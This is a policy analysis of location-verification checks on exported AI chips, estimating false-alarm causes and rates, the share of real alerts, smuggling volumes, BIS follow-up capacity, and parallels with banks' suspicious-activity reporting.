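A chip may fail permanently without any warning to the tracker. One GPU in Lablup's cluster had been correcting its own memory errors for weeks, at a growing rate, without producing a fault code. Then its machine stopped recognizing it, and staff replaced it. A tracker would have recorded one chip going silent while the other seven in the machine kept reporting, followed by a chip with a new identity in the same machine. That pattern fits a repair, but it doesn't show where the old chip went, which matters if a holder invents repairs to hide diversion.

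The old chip may go to a repair center in another country. If the maker refurbishes it and sends it to a different customer, its next reply could come from a site that doesn't match its registry entry. The return paperwork should therefore list the serial numbers of the old chip and its replacement, and the maker should update the registry when the old chip arrives.

Spare chips can't respond to checks while they are in their boxes, and they may stay there for a year before anyone needs them. In a simulation, Cui and colleagues found that a month-long job on 608 H100s would need about 31 spare GPUs. But some spares are kept running. Operators of Lablup's cluster often used its three spare machines for smaller jobs, so the chips in them could have responded to checks.

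Enforcement would also cause some chips to move. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS pick chips at random and require their holders to ship them within a day or two to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office. A chip in the mail to BIS looks the same as any other silent chip, so the registry has to record the request.

When an owner moves a whole cluster, thousands of chips stop reporting within hours. They stay silent, perhaps for weeks, while the owner ships and reinstalls them, and then report from the new site. If the owner gave notice of the move in advance, BIS can check that the right number of chips arrived by the expected date. Without that notice, the arrival produces thousands of false alarms like those from the unreported transfer from Johor to Osaka.

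A lawful resale can make a chip stop reporting for a long time and then reappear at a new location, under a new owner or both. The seller wipes the machines, which removes the monitoring software, and the chips then travel to a buyer who may take weeks to enroll them. A contract and the export authorization can explain the change only if the buyer named in both now operates the chips.

A scrapped chip never reports again, so no later check can confirm that it was scrapped. The best evidence is a recycler's certificate listing the serial numbers of the chips it destroyed. Prices can also help test the owner's claim. According to AsiaOne, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s at the end of October 2026, about three times the price a year earlier. At such prices, an owner has little reason to destroy working chips, so a claim to have scrapped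 hundreds of them deserves more scrutiny than a claim to have scrapped a few that had failed.

### Silence at a site where nothing has moved

In the smallest cases, a single chip stops reporting. Cui and colleagues note that a loose connection between a GPU and its board can make the GPU disappear from its machine. Reinstalling the operating system on a machine with eight chips can delete the monitoring software, so all eight stop reporting even though they still work. If the owner adopts a new standard installation that lacks the software, each machine will go silent as it receives that installation.

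Network faults can affect one machine or a whole row. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on unreliable network links, cites Alibaba figures showing that each month 0.057% of the links between a server's network card and its switch fail, and 0.051% of those switches crash or have critical errors. A fleet of 100,000 chips with one link each would have about 57 link failures a month. If each switch served 128 chips, a switch would fail about every two and a half months and could stop all 128 chips from reporting. Alibaba connects each server to two switches to prevent this.

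*MCCL* cites a more pessimistic estimate, in which a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has its first link failure in less than half an hour. It assumes that links last five years on average, which would mean nearly 1,700 failures a month, about 30 times Alibaba's rate. Alibaba's rate is a better basis for planning because it was measured, while the five-year lifetime is hypothetical. Even Alibaba's rate may overstate the number of silent chips, because many of these links carry only traffic between GPUs. Lablup's cluster had separate networks for training, storage and management, so a chip could still report over one network when another was down.

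Site-wide outages silence far more chips. NCSA announced eight for Delta in about 28 months, none of them caused by GPU errors. Three came from network problems, two from file-system errors, two from maintenance and one from a tornado that disturbed the power supply. At Delta's rate, an owner with 20 sites of 5,000 chips each would have five or six such outages a month, which would silence about 28,000 chips. Commercial data centers probably have fewer outages, since their customers pay for continuous service. A cooling failure would have the same effect as a power cut, because chips shut down when they overheat.

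These large silences are often the easiest to explain. IAPS expects regulators to monitor groups of chips that share a feature, such as a buyer or shipper, instead of individual chips. If they also group chips by site, one maintenance notice or utility record can explain 5,000 alerts. How many chips resume reporting afterwards matters more than the outage itself. If 4,992 chips come back but the eight in one server don't, the owner should have to explain what happened to that server.

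Attestation can fail at many sites at once. If an owner installs new firmware before Nvidia has updated its list of expected measurements, every updated chip could fail attestation, even if it replies promptly and hasn't moved. Certificates, which vouch for a chip's or server's cryptographic key, can also expire, and those from the same batch may expire together. If a certificate on the verifier's side expires, chips belonging to many unrelated owners could fail in the same minute, which would be a good sign that the verifier is at fault.

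The rate of these lapses is hard to estimate, but Lablup describes a similar one. After a hardware replacement, nobody renewed the GPUs' software licenses, and the affected machines couldn't rejoin the cluster. Attempts to restart training failed for hours. The operators later switched to licenses that can move between machines.

Some owners keep sensitive work on "air-gapped" networks, which have no outside connection, so every chip there is silent from the first day. The offline mode of Nvidia's software doesn't help, because a saved file can't replace a timed exchange with a landmark. BIS would have to exempt these sites from timing checks and use other methods. Random return requests would suit them, because the holder can ship a chip even if it has never been online.

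### Expected numbers in a fleet of 100,000 chips

The table below assumes eight chips to a machine, 20 sites of 5,000 chips each, and a service life of five years, so about 1,700 chips arrive and 1,700 leave each month. Entries marked M are based on measurements, and those marked A are assumptions chosen only to indicate the scale. The monthly numbers are averages, but a relocation, for example, silences 5,000 chips in one month and none in the next eleven.

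Most of the measured entries are for faults that staff fix within a day or two. Every number for storage, relocation and scrapping is an assumption, and these cause the silences that last longest and look most like diversion.

| Cause | Chips a month | Usual duration | What the tracker sees | Record that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery and installation | 1,700 (A) | 3–8 weeks (A) | No first report yet | Carrier tracking, warehouse receipt, installation log |
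| Storage while a site waits for power | 420, if one site a year is late (A) | 6 months (A) | No first report from a whole order | Warehouse count, grid connection agreement |
| GPU drops out of its machine | 220, from two events (M) | Hours (M) | One chip silent, seven answering | Fault log, repair ticket |
| Machine unreachable | 1,750, from two events (M) | Hours (M) | Eight chips silent together | Fault log, repair ticket |
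| Physical replacement | 37, from six events (M) | Permanent, or until reuse (A) | One chip silent, a new one in the same machine | Return paperwork with both serial numbers |
| Network link failure | 57 (M) | Hours (A) | One chip or machine silent | Switch log |
| Switch failure | 51 (M) | Hours (A) | A whole rack or row silent | Switch log |
| Unplanned site outage | 21,000, from six events (M) | Hours to days (A) | 5,000 chips silent together | Utility or network provider's record |
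| Planned site shutdown | 7,000, from two events (M) | Hours to days (A) | The same, at an announced time | Maintenance notice sent in advance |
| Failed firmware update or expired certificate | 830, if one lapse a year affects 10,000 chips (A) | Hours to days (A) | Prompt replies that fail attestation | Update log, certificate dates |
| Monitoring software removed | 100 (A) | Days to weeks (A) | Whole machines silent, one after another | Installation log, then a fresh check |
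| Air-gapped network | 1,000 at all times (A) | Permanent (A) | No report ever | Exemption in the authorization, inspection or return request |
| Cluster relocation | 420, if one site a year moves (A) | 2–6 weeks (A) | A site goes silent, then answers from elsewhere | Advance notice, shipping records, intake count |
| Resale or scrapping | 1,700 (A) | Weeks if resold, permanent if scrapped (A) | Silence, sometimes followed by a new location | Sales contract and authorization, or destruction certificate |

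## How many alerts to expect, and how many would be real

In a fleet of 100,000 chips, the causes of false alarms listed above affect about 36,000 chips a month, or roughly 8% of the fleet a week. Most of these chips respond again within hours or days. Suppose the verifier ignores these short silences, and registry entries explain in advance four out of five deliveries, moves, sales and other long absences. About 0.5% of innocent chips would still raise an alert each week. This figure depends on many assumptions, but it is a reasonable starting point.

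Bayes' rule gives the share of alerts that are real:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The numerator is the share of all chips that are diverted and raise an alert. The denominator adds the share that are not diverted but also raise one.

### The first sweep and an ordinary week

Suppose a system tracks 1,000,000 chips, detects 90% of those that have been diverted, and falsely flags 0.5% of the rest each week. If smugglers have already diverted 10,000 of the chips, the first sweep produces 9,000 true alerts and 4,950 false ones, so about 65% of the alerts are real.

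In later weeks, those 9,000 chips are open cases and no longer count as new alerts. If smugglers divert another 10,000 chips over the year, about 192 go missing each week, and the checks catch 173 of them. Machines still break down and owners still forget to update the registry, so chips that were not diverted produce another 4,950 alerts a week. Only about 3% of each week's new alerts are real.

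The agency can discover the existing stock of diverted chips only once, but false alarms recur every week, so a running system's precision depends on the flow of new diversions. Even with the first sweep included, the first year would bring about 17,800 true alerts and 257,400 false ones, so 6% would be real. Of the 1,000 diverted chips that the first sweep missed, about 900 would turn up in the second week if the check had missed them by chance, but none would if their holders had found a way to fool it.

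The first week of checks may not find more smuggled chips than an ordinary week. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require location checks or other safeguards on exported AI chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on any covered chip that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. Under that wording, chips smuggled before then would mostly stay outside the system, since the people holding them have no reason to enroll them. The first sweep would therefore have almost no smuggled chips to find.

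Computer security researchers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson considered a network that generates a million log records a day, 20 of them from intruders. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson concluded that such a system is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognize intrusions.

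### Changing the inputs

The table changes one input of the ordinary week at a time.

| Change from the example | True alerts a week | False alerts a week | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 173 | 4,950 | 3% |
| Detection rate 100% | 192 | 4,950 | 4% |
| Detection rate 50% | 96 | 4,950 | 2% |
| False-alarm rate 2% | 173 | 19,800 | 0.9% |
| False-alarm rate 0.05% | 173 | 495 | 26% |
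| False-alarm rate 0.01% | 173 | 99 | 64% |
| 1,000 new diversions a year | 17 | 4,950 | 0.3% |
| 80,000 new diversions a year | 1,385 | 4,950 | 22% |

Detecting every diverted chip would barely increase the share of alerts that are real, while cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold would raise it from 3% to 26%. For half of the alerts to be real, no more than about one compliant chip in 5,700 could raise an alert in a given week.

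A larger fleet produces more alerts to investigate, but the share that are real stays the same as long as diversions grow in proportion. Checking more often can lower that share. Checking daily instead of weekly gives an innocent chip seven chances a week to fail rather than one, but doesn't increase the number of diverted chips.

Precision also falls if tracking deters smugglers. If they cut their diversions by 90%, the share of alerts that are real drops from 3% to 0.3%, so a low share could mean either that the checks are deterring smugglers or that they are failing to catch them.

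### How many chips smugglers divert

The example's figure of 1% a year is invented. Public estimates of smuggling into China suggest a higher figure, but they are very uncertain.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates how many chips were smuggled in 2024. CNAS, a Washington think tank, gives the range as 10,000 to several hundred thousand in its 2025 announcement of the paper. Part of the evidence was 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per listing for servers and 400 per listing for separate cards. This implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS (2025) calls the data "patchy and likely unreliable".

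The most detailed estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. Epoch AI estimates the total in two ways. The first, based on diversion, starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege that about 157,000 chips were diverted or went missing. Epoch AI then lowers the total to account for allegations that may be false and raises it to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that about a quarter of diversion comes to light, with a range of 10% to 80%.

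The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for chips that buyers import without a dealer.

Epoch AI also compares its results with those of CNAS and of Aqib Zakaria at ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology. The bracketed ranges are 90% intervals.

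| Chips smuggled into China | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |

CSET cites a figure of over 450,000 for the two years, which is close to Epoch AI's 466,000. Epoch AI's headline number, 660,000, is larger because it measures computing power in H100-equivalents, and a newer Blackwell chip counts as more than one H100.

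The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk projected its 2025 figure from the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI borrowed parts of the CNAS model for the resale part of its own. All three also depend on how much smuggling stays hidden. CSET's Feldgoise told Tavenner in an interview that it matters a great deal whether that share is 50% or 90%. If all of the 157,000 chips alleged to have been smuggled really were, the total would be 314,000 with 50% hidden and 1.57 million with 90% hidden.

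Some of the alleged diversions may be false alarms. Nearly a third of the 157,000 chips belong to Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, and Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none of these was diverted. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 and found about 86,000 of the at least 136,000 chips it had imported, which left 50,000 unaccounted for. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Nvidia later visited more warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling, but US officials still suspect that some of its chips reached China. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters that they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. The case shows that a single large alert can stay unresolved for a long time, even after a physical count.

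Calculating a base rate also requires the number of controlled chips abroad. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia disclosed that it had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025. That total includes chips in the United States, so the number abroad must be lower. If half of the 7 million were abroad, Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025 would mean that smugglers diverted 8% of them in a year. In a fleet of a million chips, that rate would produce 80,000 diversions, as in the last row of the table of inputs, where 22% of alerts are real. At the low and high ends of Epoch AI's range, about 10% and 43% of alerts would be real.

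These are probably upper limits for a tracking system, because smugglers would prefer untracked chips and looser US rules now let Chinese buyers get some models legally. If the false-alarm rate really is 0.5%, it seems fair to guess that between 3% and 20% of alerts would be real.

### Countries and customers with higher rates

An average over all chips hides large differences. Smugglers need a country where they can import chips lawfully and from which they can ship them on to China. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, although customs records can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as how each country treats goods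 in transit.

The US government also treats some countries as riskier. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department issued a rule in November 2026 requiring licenses for AI chip sales to five more countries. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) lists them as Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. False-alarm rates also vary by country, since it is much harder to show that a chip is outside China when it is in Hanoi than when it is in Singapore. An alert from Singapore could therefore be stronger evidence of diversion than one from Hanoi, even if diversion were equally common in both.

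Differences between customers are probably larger still. In Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for about 130,000 of the 157,000 chips. According to Grunewald, most of the known cases involved a little-known company that ordered far more chips than its business seemed to need. One Bangkok firm reportedly received at least $2.5 billion of servers, which would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, when Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total.

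Suppose that 50,000 of the million tracked chips belong to customers of this kind, and that those chips account for 80% of new diversions. They would produce about 138 true and 250 false alerts a week, so 36% of their alerts would be real. The other 950,000 chips would produce about 35 true and 4,750 false alerts, so fewer than 1% would be real. Because the check is the same for both groups, this gap comes entirely from their different base rates of diversion, which is the reason for scoring customers by risk.

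The known cases may exaggerate the concentration, however, because a $2.5 billion scheme is easier to discover than a small one. In 2024, Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 distributors in China, many of whom said they had only dozens of chips. Checks on foreign data centers would also not cover some routes. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, identifies university purchases as one pathway, alongside shipments through Southeast Asia.

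### Counting incidents instead of chips

A single incident, such as a bad software update or an unreported move, can trigger false alerts on many chips. If the 4,950 weekly false alerts come from 50 incidents that affect about 100 chips each, and the verifier groups alerts by site and time, its staff would investigate 50 innocent incidents a week, or 2,600 a year. Grouping would reduce their workload by 99%.

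The effect of grouping on precision depends on how smugglers divide up their 10,000 chips. If they take one server of eight chips at a time, they cause 1,250 incidents a year, and about a third of all incidents are real. If they take 500 chips at a time, they cause only 20 incidents a year, and fewer than 1% are real. Grouping lowers the share of real cases in the second example, but the agency is still much better off because it has 2,620 incidents to review instead of 266,000 alerts, and each real incident leads to 500 chips.

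Real diversions may well come in such bursts. The Super Micro indictment alleges that $510 million worth of servers reached China between April and May 2025 alone. A system that tracked such a scheme would produce no real alerts from it in most weeks and thousands in a few, so hardly any week would come close to the average of 173.

False alarms also come in bursts. A cut cable or an expired certificate could produce 50,000 alerts in a day. An agency staffed only for the average week would fall behind after each large outage and still be clearing the backlog when the next real case arrived.

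### When another failed check adds little

Another way to reduce false alarms is to raise an alert only after several failed checks in a row. This would work well if each failure were independent of the last. If 0.5% of innocent chips fail any given check, only 0.0025% would fail two in a row, or 25 innocent chips in the example. Of the 173 diverted chips that failed the first check, 156 would also fail the second, so 86% of alerts would be real.

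But failures are not independent. A chip that failed last week because it was in a warehouse is probably still there. Suppose one innocent failure in five has a cause that lasts for weeks. Of the 4,950 innocent chips that fail the first check, 990 will fail the second for the same reason, and about 20 of the others will fail again by chance. The agency is left with 156 real alerts and 1,010 false ones, so 13% of its alerts are real instead of 86%.

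The first failure has a likelihood ratio of 180, because 90% of diverted chips fail and only 0.5% of innocent ones do. Among chips that have already failed once, 90% of the diverted ones fail again, but so do 20% of the innocent ones, which gives a ratio of about 4.4. By the third check, nearly all the remaining innocent chips have a long-lasting problem and fail at least as often as the diverted ones, so the ratio is about 1 and a third failure is not evidence of diversion. Someone who treated the three failures as independent and multiplied 180 × 180 × 180 would have concluded that diversion was almost certain.

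Repeating the test once is still worthwhile. It removes more than three-quarters of the alerts, including 17 real ones, some of which later checks may catch. After that, the agency needs evidence that wouldn't fail for the same reason. Testing a chip from a second landmark helps if the first landmark had a bad connection, but not if the chip is unplugged. Shipping records or a live video of the rack could resolve the alert in either case.

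A rule that requires two weekly failures also gives a smuggler an extra week to move the chips and perhaps order more. For large groups of chips at risky customers, a verifier might reasonably act on the first failure, and wait for a second in all other cases.

### How many alerts BIS could follow up

Without grouping or repeat checks, the example produces about 266,000 alerts a year. At one hour each, reviewing them would take about 150 people working full time. As a rough comparison, BIS in the early 2020s had 500 to 600 employees and about a dozen export control officers abroad. It completed roughly 1,000 to 1,500 end-use checks a year, in which officials confirm that an exported item is where it should be and that the buyer is using it as promised. Those checks covered every kind of controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts.

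The agency may grow considerably. But even if it received the full $450 million the administration has requested for fiscal year 2027 and spent it all on chip alerts, it would have only about $1,700 per alert.

Grouping makes the task more realistic. If one in ten of the 2,620 yearly incidents needed a visit, BIS would have to make about 260 visits a year, roughly a fifth of the number of checks it made annually in the early 2020s. That would be a heavy but not impossible load for one product. A phone call or a document would have to resolve the other 90%, and someone would have to judge whether the document was genuine. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that accredited private auditors could do some of this work, though no accreditation system exists yet.

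### CSET's comparison with inspections

CSET's researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what ping-based checks and physical inspections would each cost and how many diverted chips each would detect. Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any scenario.

Such a one-sided result is impressive because the scenarios varied the assumptions. But Feldgoise described the comparison in terms of cost and chips detected, and did not mention false alarms. A method can do well on both measures and still produce more alerts than the agency can handle, if the cost includes running the checks but not following them up. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), which opposes the tracking plans, says that CSET's report acknowledges that chips may lose their connection. R Street also complains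 that researchers have shown a global network to be feasible but have done little to assess the trade-offs.

Follow-up costs could change the comparison. In the ordinary week, the agency has to close about 30 alerts for each diverted chip it finds. That costs about $3,000 per diverted chip at $100 an alert, but about $59,000 at $2,000 an alert, which is nearly twice what the servers in the Super Micro case cost per chip. Keeping a chip out of China may be worth more to the US government than the chip's price, but whether follow-up is worth the money still depends on how much it costs to dismiss a false alarm.

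An alert that is right only 3% of the time can still make inspections far more productive. In an ordinary week, about one in 5,200 tracked chips is newly diverted, compared with one in 30 among chips with alerts. Even if there had been no earlier checks and 1% of all chips were missing, alerts would about triple inspectors' odds of finding a missing chip compared with choosing at random. This supports CSET's view that inspections should supplement ping-based checks.

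### The dispute over the burden

Soon after the Chip Security Act was introduced, Joseph Hoefer, a government relations strategist, wrote that legitimate companies would have to spend time and money "reporting false positives", while smugglers went on using shell companies and resellers. *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) doesn't estimate how many false positives there would be, but a calculation with plausible inputs shows that most alerts would be false.

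The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents chipmakers including Nvidia, has objected more broadly. In July 2025, it joined other industry groups in a letter that called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a feasibility review first, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In March 2026, it described the mandates as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that chip tracking was feasible. Nvidia did not confirm this. Even if Foster is right, a company may be able to build a tracking system without knowing how many false alarms it will produce.

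AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that location data would help regulators spot suspicious activity and direct their limited resources better. That is compatible with Hoefer's prediction, because a list in which one chip in 30 is diverted is a poor basis for accusations, but checking it would still be a much better way to find diverted chips than checking the whole fleet.

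The bigger disagreement is over who would sort the alerts. That depends on what companies would have to report, and descriptions of the bill differ on this. The Foundation for American Innovation describes a duty to notify the Commerce Department whenever a chip's location changes or doesn't match the license application. Under that rule, BIS would hear about every server that a company lawfully moved without updating its records. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a narrower duty to report "credible evidence" of diversion or tampering. *Separating Fact From Fiction*, a fact sheet by supporters of the bill, uses the same phrase in one place but says elsewhere that companies would notify the government only after confirming a diversion.

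The narrowest version would spare BIS nearly all the false alarms by passing them to the companies, and Hoefer objects to that shift. It would also let chip sellers decide which alerts the government sees. The same fact sheet argues that these companies profit from every chip they sell, wherever it ends up, and quotes the White House AI adviser David Sacks as saying they "turn a blind eye" to smuggling. If that is true, they have a reason to accept weak explanations, and BIS would need to audit a sample of the alerts they close.

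## What banks' suspicious-activity reports show about over-reporting

For decades, banks have had to sort through many alerts, most of them false. The Bank Secrecy Act, a US law from 1970, requires them to help the government detect money laundering. Since 1996 they have had to report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury Department's financial intelligence unit. A chipmaker that had to report suspected diversion to BIS would face many of the same decisions, including how much suspicion justifies a report.

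### From an alert to a report

Suppose a restaurant owner who normally deposits about $3,000 in cash a week deposits $9,500 on each of three days in a row. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and splitting a deposit to avoid that report is a crime called structuring. The bank's monitoring software therefore raises an alert, and an analyst reviews the account. If the restaurant has just catered a festival, the analyst closes the alert. If nothing explains the deposits, the analyst passes the case to an investigator, and the bank may then send FinCEN a suspicious-activity report (SAR), a form that names the people involved and describes what they did.

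A bank must file a suspicious-activity report (SAR) on a transaction involving at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the transaction involves money from a crime, is meant to evade reporting rules, or meets another of the law's criteria. The deadline is 30 days after the bank detects the facts that call for a report, or 60 days if it can't identify a suspect at first (FinCEN, 2025).

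A bank can be penalized for failing to report suspicious activity, but not for reporting a customer who turns out to be innocent. Before adjustment for inflation, the maximum civil penalty for a willful violation is $25,000 or the amount of the transaction up to $100,000, whichever is greater. Penalties for multiple violations add up. A willful failure to file can also be a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties, nearly all from TD Bank. In August 2026 the agency fined the brokerage UBS Financial Services $125 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

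### How many alerts and reports lead to anything

Financial institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives about 4.1 million for calendar year 2025, including 2.2 million from banks and credit unions. The two periods overlap by nine months, so the totals probably also differ in what they count as a filing.

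The best-known American figures on the stages before and after filing come from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks. Nineteen member banks reported reviewing about 16 million alerts and filing over 640,000 SARs in 2017, or roughly one SAR for every 25 alerts. At the median bank among those that tracked law enforcement inquiries, 4% of SARs led to one. If that rate held for all 19 banks, about one alert in 625 led to an inquiry.

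These figures are nearly ten years old, cover only banks with at least about $50 billion in assets, and come from an organization that wants lighter rules. But Europol, the European Union's police agency, also reported a low figure in 2017, estimating that authorities further investigated only about 10% of suspicious-transaction reports.

Neither percentage measures precision. Investigators can follow up on an innocent customer, and they can ignore a guilty one because they have no time.

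### Why a report without follow-up can still be useful

An investigator who finds what she needs in a SAR has no reason to call the bank, so the bank may never learn that anyone used the report. FinCEN keeps SARs in a database with routine reports on cash, and it counted more than 63.9 million searches of this data in fiscal year 2025. About 61.4 million of them came from agencies that have built the data into their own systems, so many were probably automated.

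Counting follow-ups can miss many links between bank reports and investigations. Only 11.7% of the investigations opened in 2025 by the criminal investigation branch of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) began with a bank report, but in 88.6% of them the main subject appeared in at least one. This doesn't prove that the reports helped, because in two-thirds of the investigations the main subject appeared in routine cash reports, which anyone with a busy cash business will accumulate.

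The FBI's figures are consistent with many investigations using reports even though few reports are followed up. In five of its programs, between 15% and 48% of active investigations had links to SARs or cash reports. Yet only about 20,000 SARs concerned subjects in those programs, compared with the 4.8 million that institutions filed that year. Other agencies also use the database, and some reports will first become useful years from now, so more than 20,000 must eventually prove useful.

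The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies for a 2020 study. More than 72% said they had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. According to GAO, FinCEN estimated that doubling the $5,000 threshold would have reduced banks' SARs by 21% in 2018, but law enforcement agencies were wary of losing reports. In FinCEN's own survey, about nine in ten of the 1,400 users who responded found the data valuable, though the agency warns that low response rates may make the results less useful.

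Banks get little feedback on which of their reports help to catch criminals. Bloomberg Law's *Making SARs More Effective* describes a system that judges reports by what is visible at filing, such as clear writing and correctly checked boxes. In *Testimony of Greg Baer*, Baer, who led a bank trade group, complained to the Senate Banking Committee that examiners grade large banks on measures such as the number of alerts and SARs, without knowing which reports helped to catch criminals. Without that feedback, a bank can't learn which kinds of alerts it could safely stop reporting. FinCEN (2026) notes in a proposed rule that Congress passed a law in 2020 calling for more routine feedback to banks.

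### The crying-wolf model

The economist Előd Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, showed how a sensible bank could end up filing so many reports that they become useless. His model has four steps:

1. A transaction is either money laundering or legal. The bank can pay to monitor it and then receives a high or a low warning signal, which is usually right but never certain.
2. The bank decides whether to file a report. Filing costs something, and the report can't convey how strong the signal was.
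3. The government sees only whether the bank filed, and decides how hard to investigate.
4. If the government proves that a transaction was money laundering and the bank didn't report it, the bank pays a fine. It pays nothing for a needless report.

A bank that has seen the signal files a report if the fine it can expect for staying quiet is greater than the cost of filing:

q × I × F > c

Here q is the probability of laundering given the signal, I is the probability that the government uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report, F is the fine and c is the cost of a report.

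Suppose that 100 of a bank's 10,000 transactions are money laundering and that the bank's signal about each transaction is right 90% of the time. The bank gets a high signal for 90 of the laundering transactions and for 990 legal ones, so 8.3% of the transactions with a high signal are laundering. Of the 8,920 transactions with a low signal, 10 (0.11%) are laundering. Suppose also that a report costs $1,000 and that the government would uncover 5% of unreported laundering.

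| Fine for a missed case | What the bank reports | Share of reports that concern laundering |
|---|---|---|
| Below $240,000 | Nothing | – |
| $240,000 to $17.8 million | The 1,080 transactions with a high signal | 8.3% |
| Above $17.8 million | All 10,000 transactions | 1% |

With the highest fines, the share of reports that concern laundering falls to the base rate, and the government could do just as well by picking transactions at random. Takáts finds that the government prosecutes no more laundering at this extreme than it would if banks did no monitoring at all, although the banks now pay for monitoring and for all the reports. (The cost of monitoring also raises the lower limit, because a bank that expects only a small fine will not bother to look.)

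The upper limit on the fine is proportional to the cost of a report. If software cut that cost from $1,000 to $50, the bank would report everything once the fine exceeded about $890,000. Takáts also concludes that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful. The government will investigate a more harmful crime more intensively even without a report, so a bank that doesn't report it is already more likely to be fined.

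He proposes three remedies. The government could reduce fines, or it could exempt banks with a good reporting record from fines for a period, known as a safe harbor. It could also charge a fee for each report, so that banks take into account the attention each one draws away from the others. It could return the money to the industry as a whole, since the fee is meant to change what banks report.

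### How well the model fits the evidence

American data up to 2004 fit the model. Takáts found that FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Banks' annual filings grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, but money-laundering prosecutions fell after peaking in 1999. In 2005 FinCEN warned of "defensive filing", in which banks report transactions to stay out of trouble, whether or not the transactions are suspicious. However, the attacks of September 11, 2001 also changed what banks looked for and what investigators worked on, and national trends alone aren't enough to separate those changes from the effect of fines.

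Two studies from Italy used more detailed data and reached different conclusions. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) examined how banks' reporting changed after on-site inspections. Banks filed more reports, particularly if the authorities took some action after the inspection. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports, so the added pressure seems to have produced more useful information.

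Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?*, studied Italy from 2009 to 2012, after the country told banks to rely more on their own judgment and less on fixed criteria. They concluded that banks probably reported more innocent transactions and missed fewer cases of laundering. But they inferred the decline in missed cases from a theoretical model, because nobody can count the laundering that banks overlook. They also cite earlier research that found less over-reporting and better reports in the Netherlands after a similar change, and more over-reporting in the United States.

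The model is consistent with all these results because, in the model, stronger penalties improve reporting up to a point and then harm it. This makes the model hard to test and apply. A regulator that doesn't know whether penalties have passed that point can't tell whether to raise or lower fines, unless it tracks how the quality of reports changes as penalties change.

Banks are a long way from reporting everything, because the 19 banks in the 2018 survey filed only one SAR for every 25 alerts. Real SARs also include a written description, so a reader can often tell a strong suspicion from a weak one, which is impossible in the model. Needless reports do little harm in a database that an investigator searches by name, but a lot if agency staff have to read each one as it arrives.

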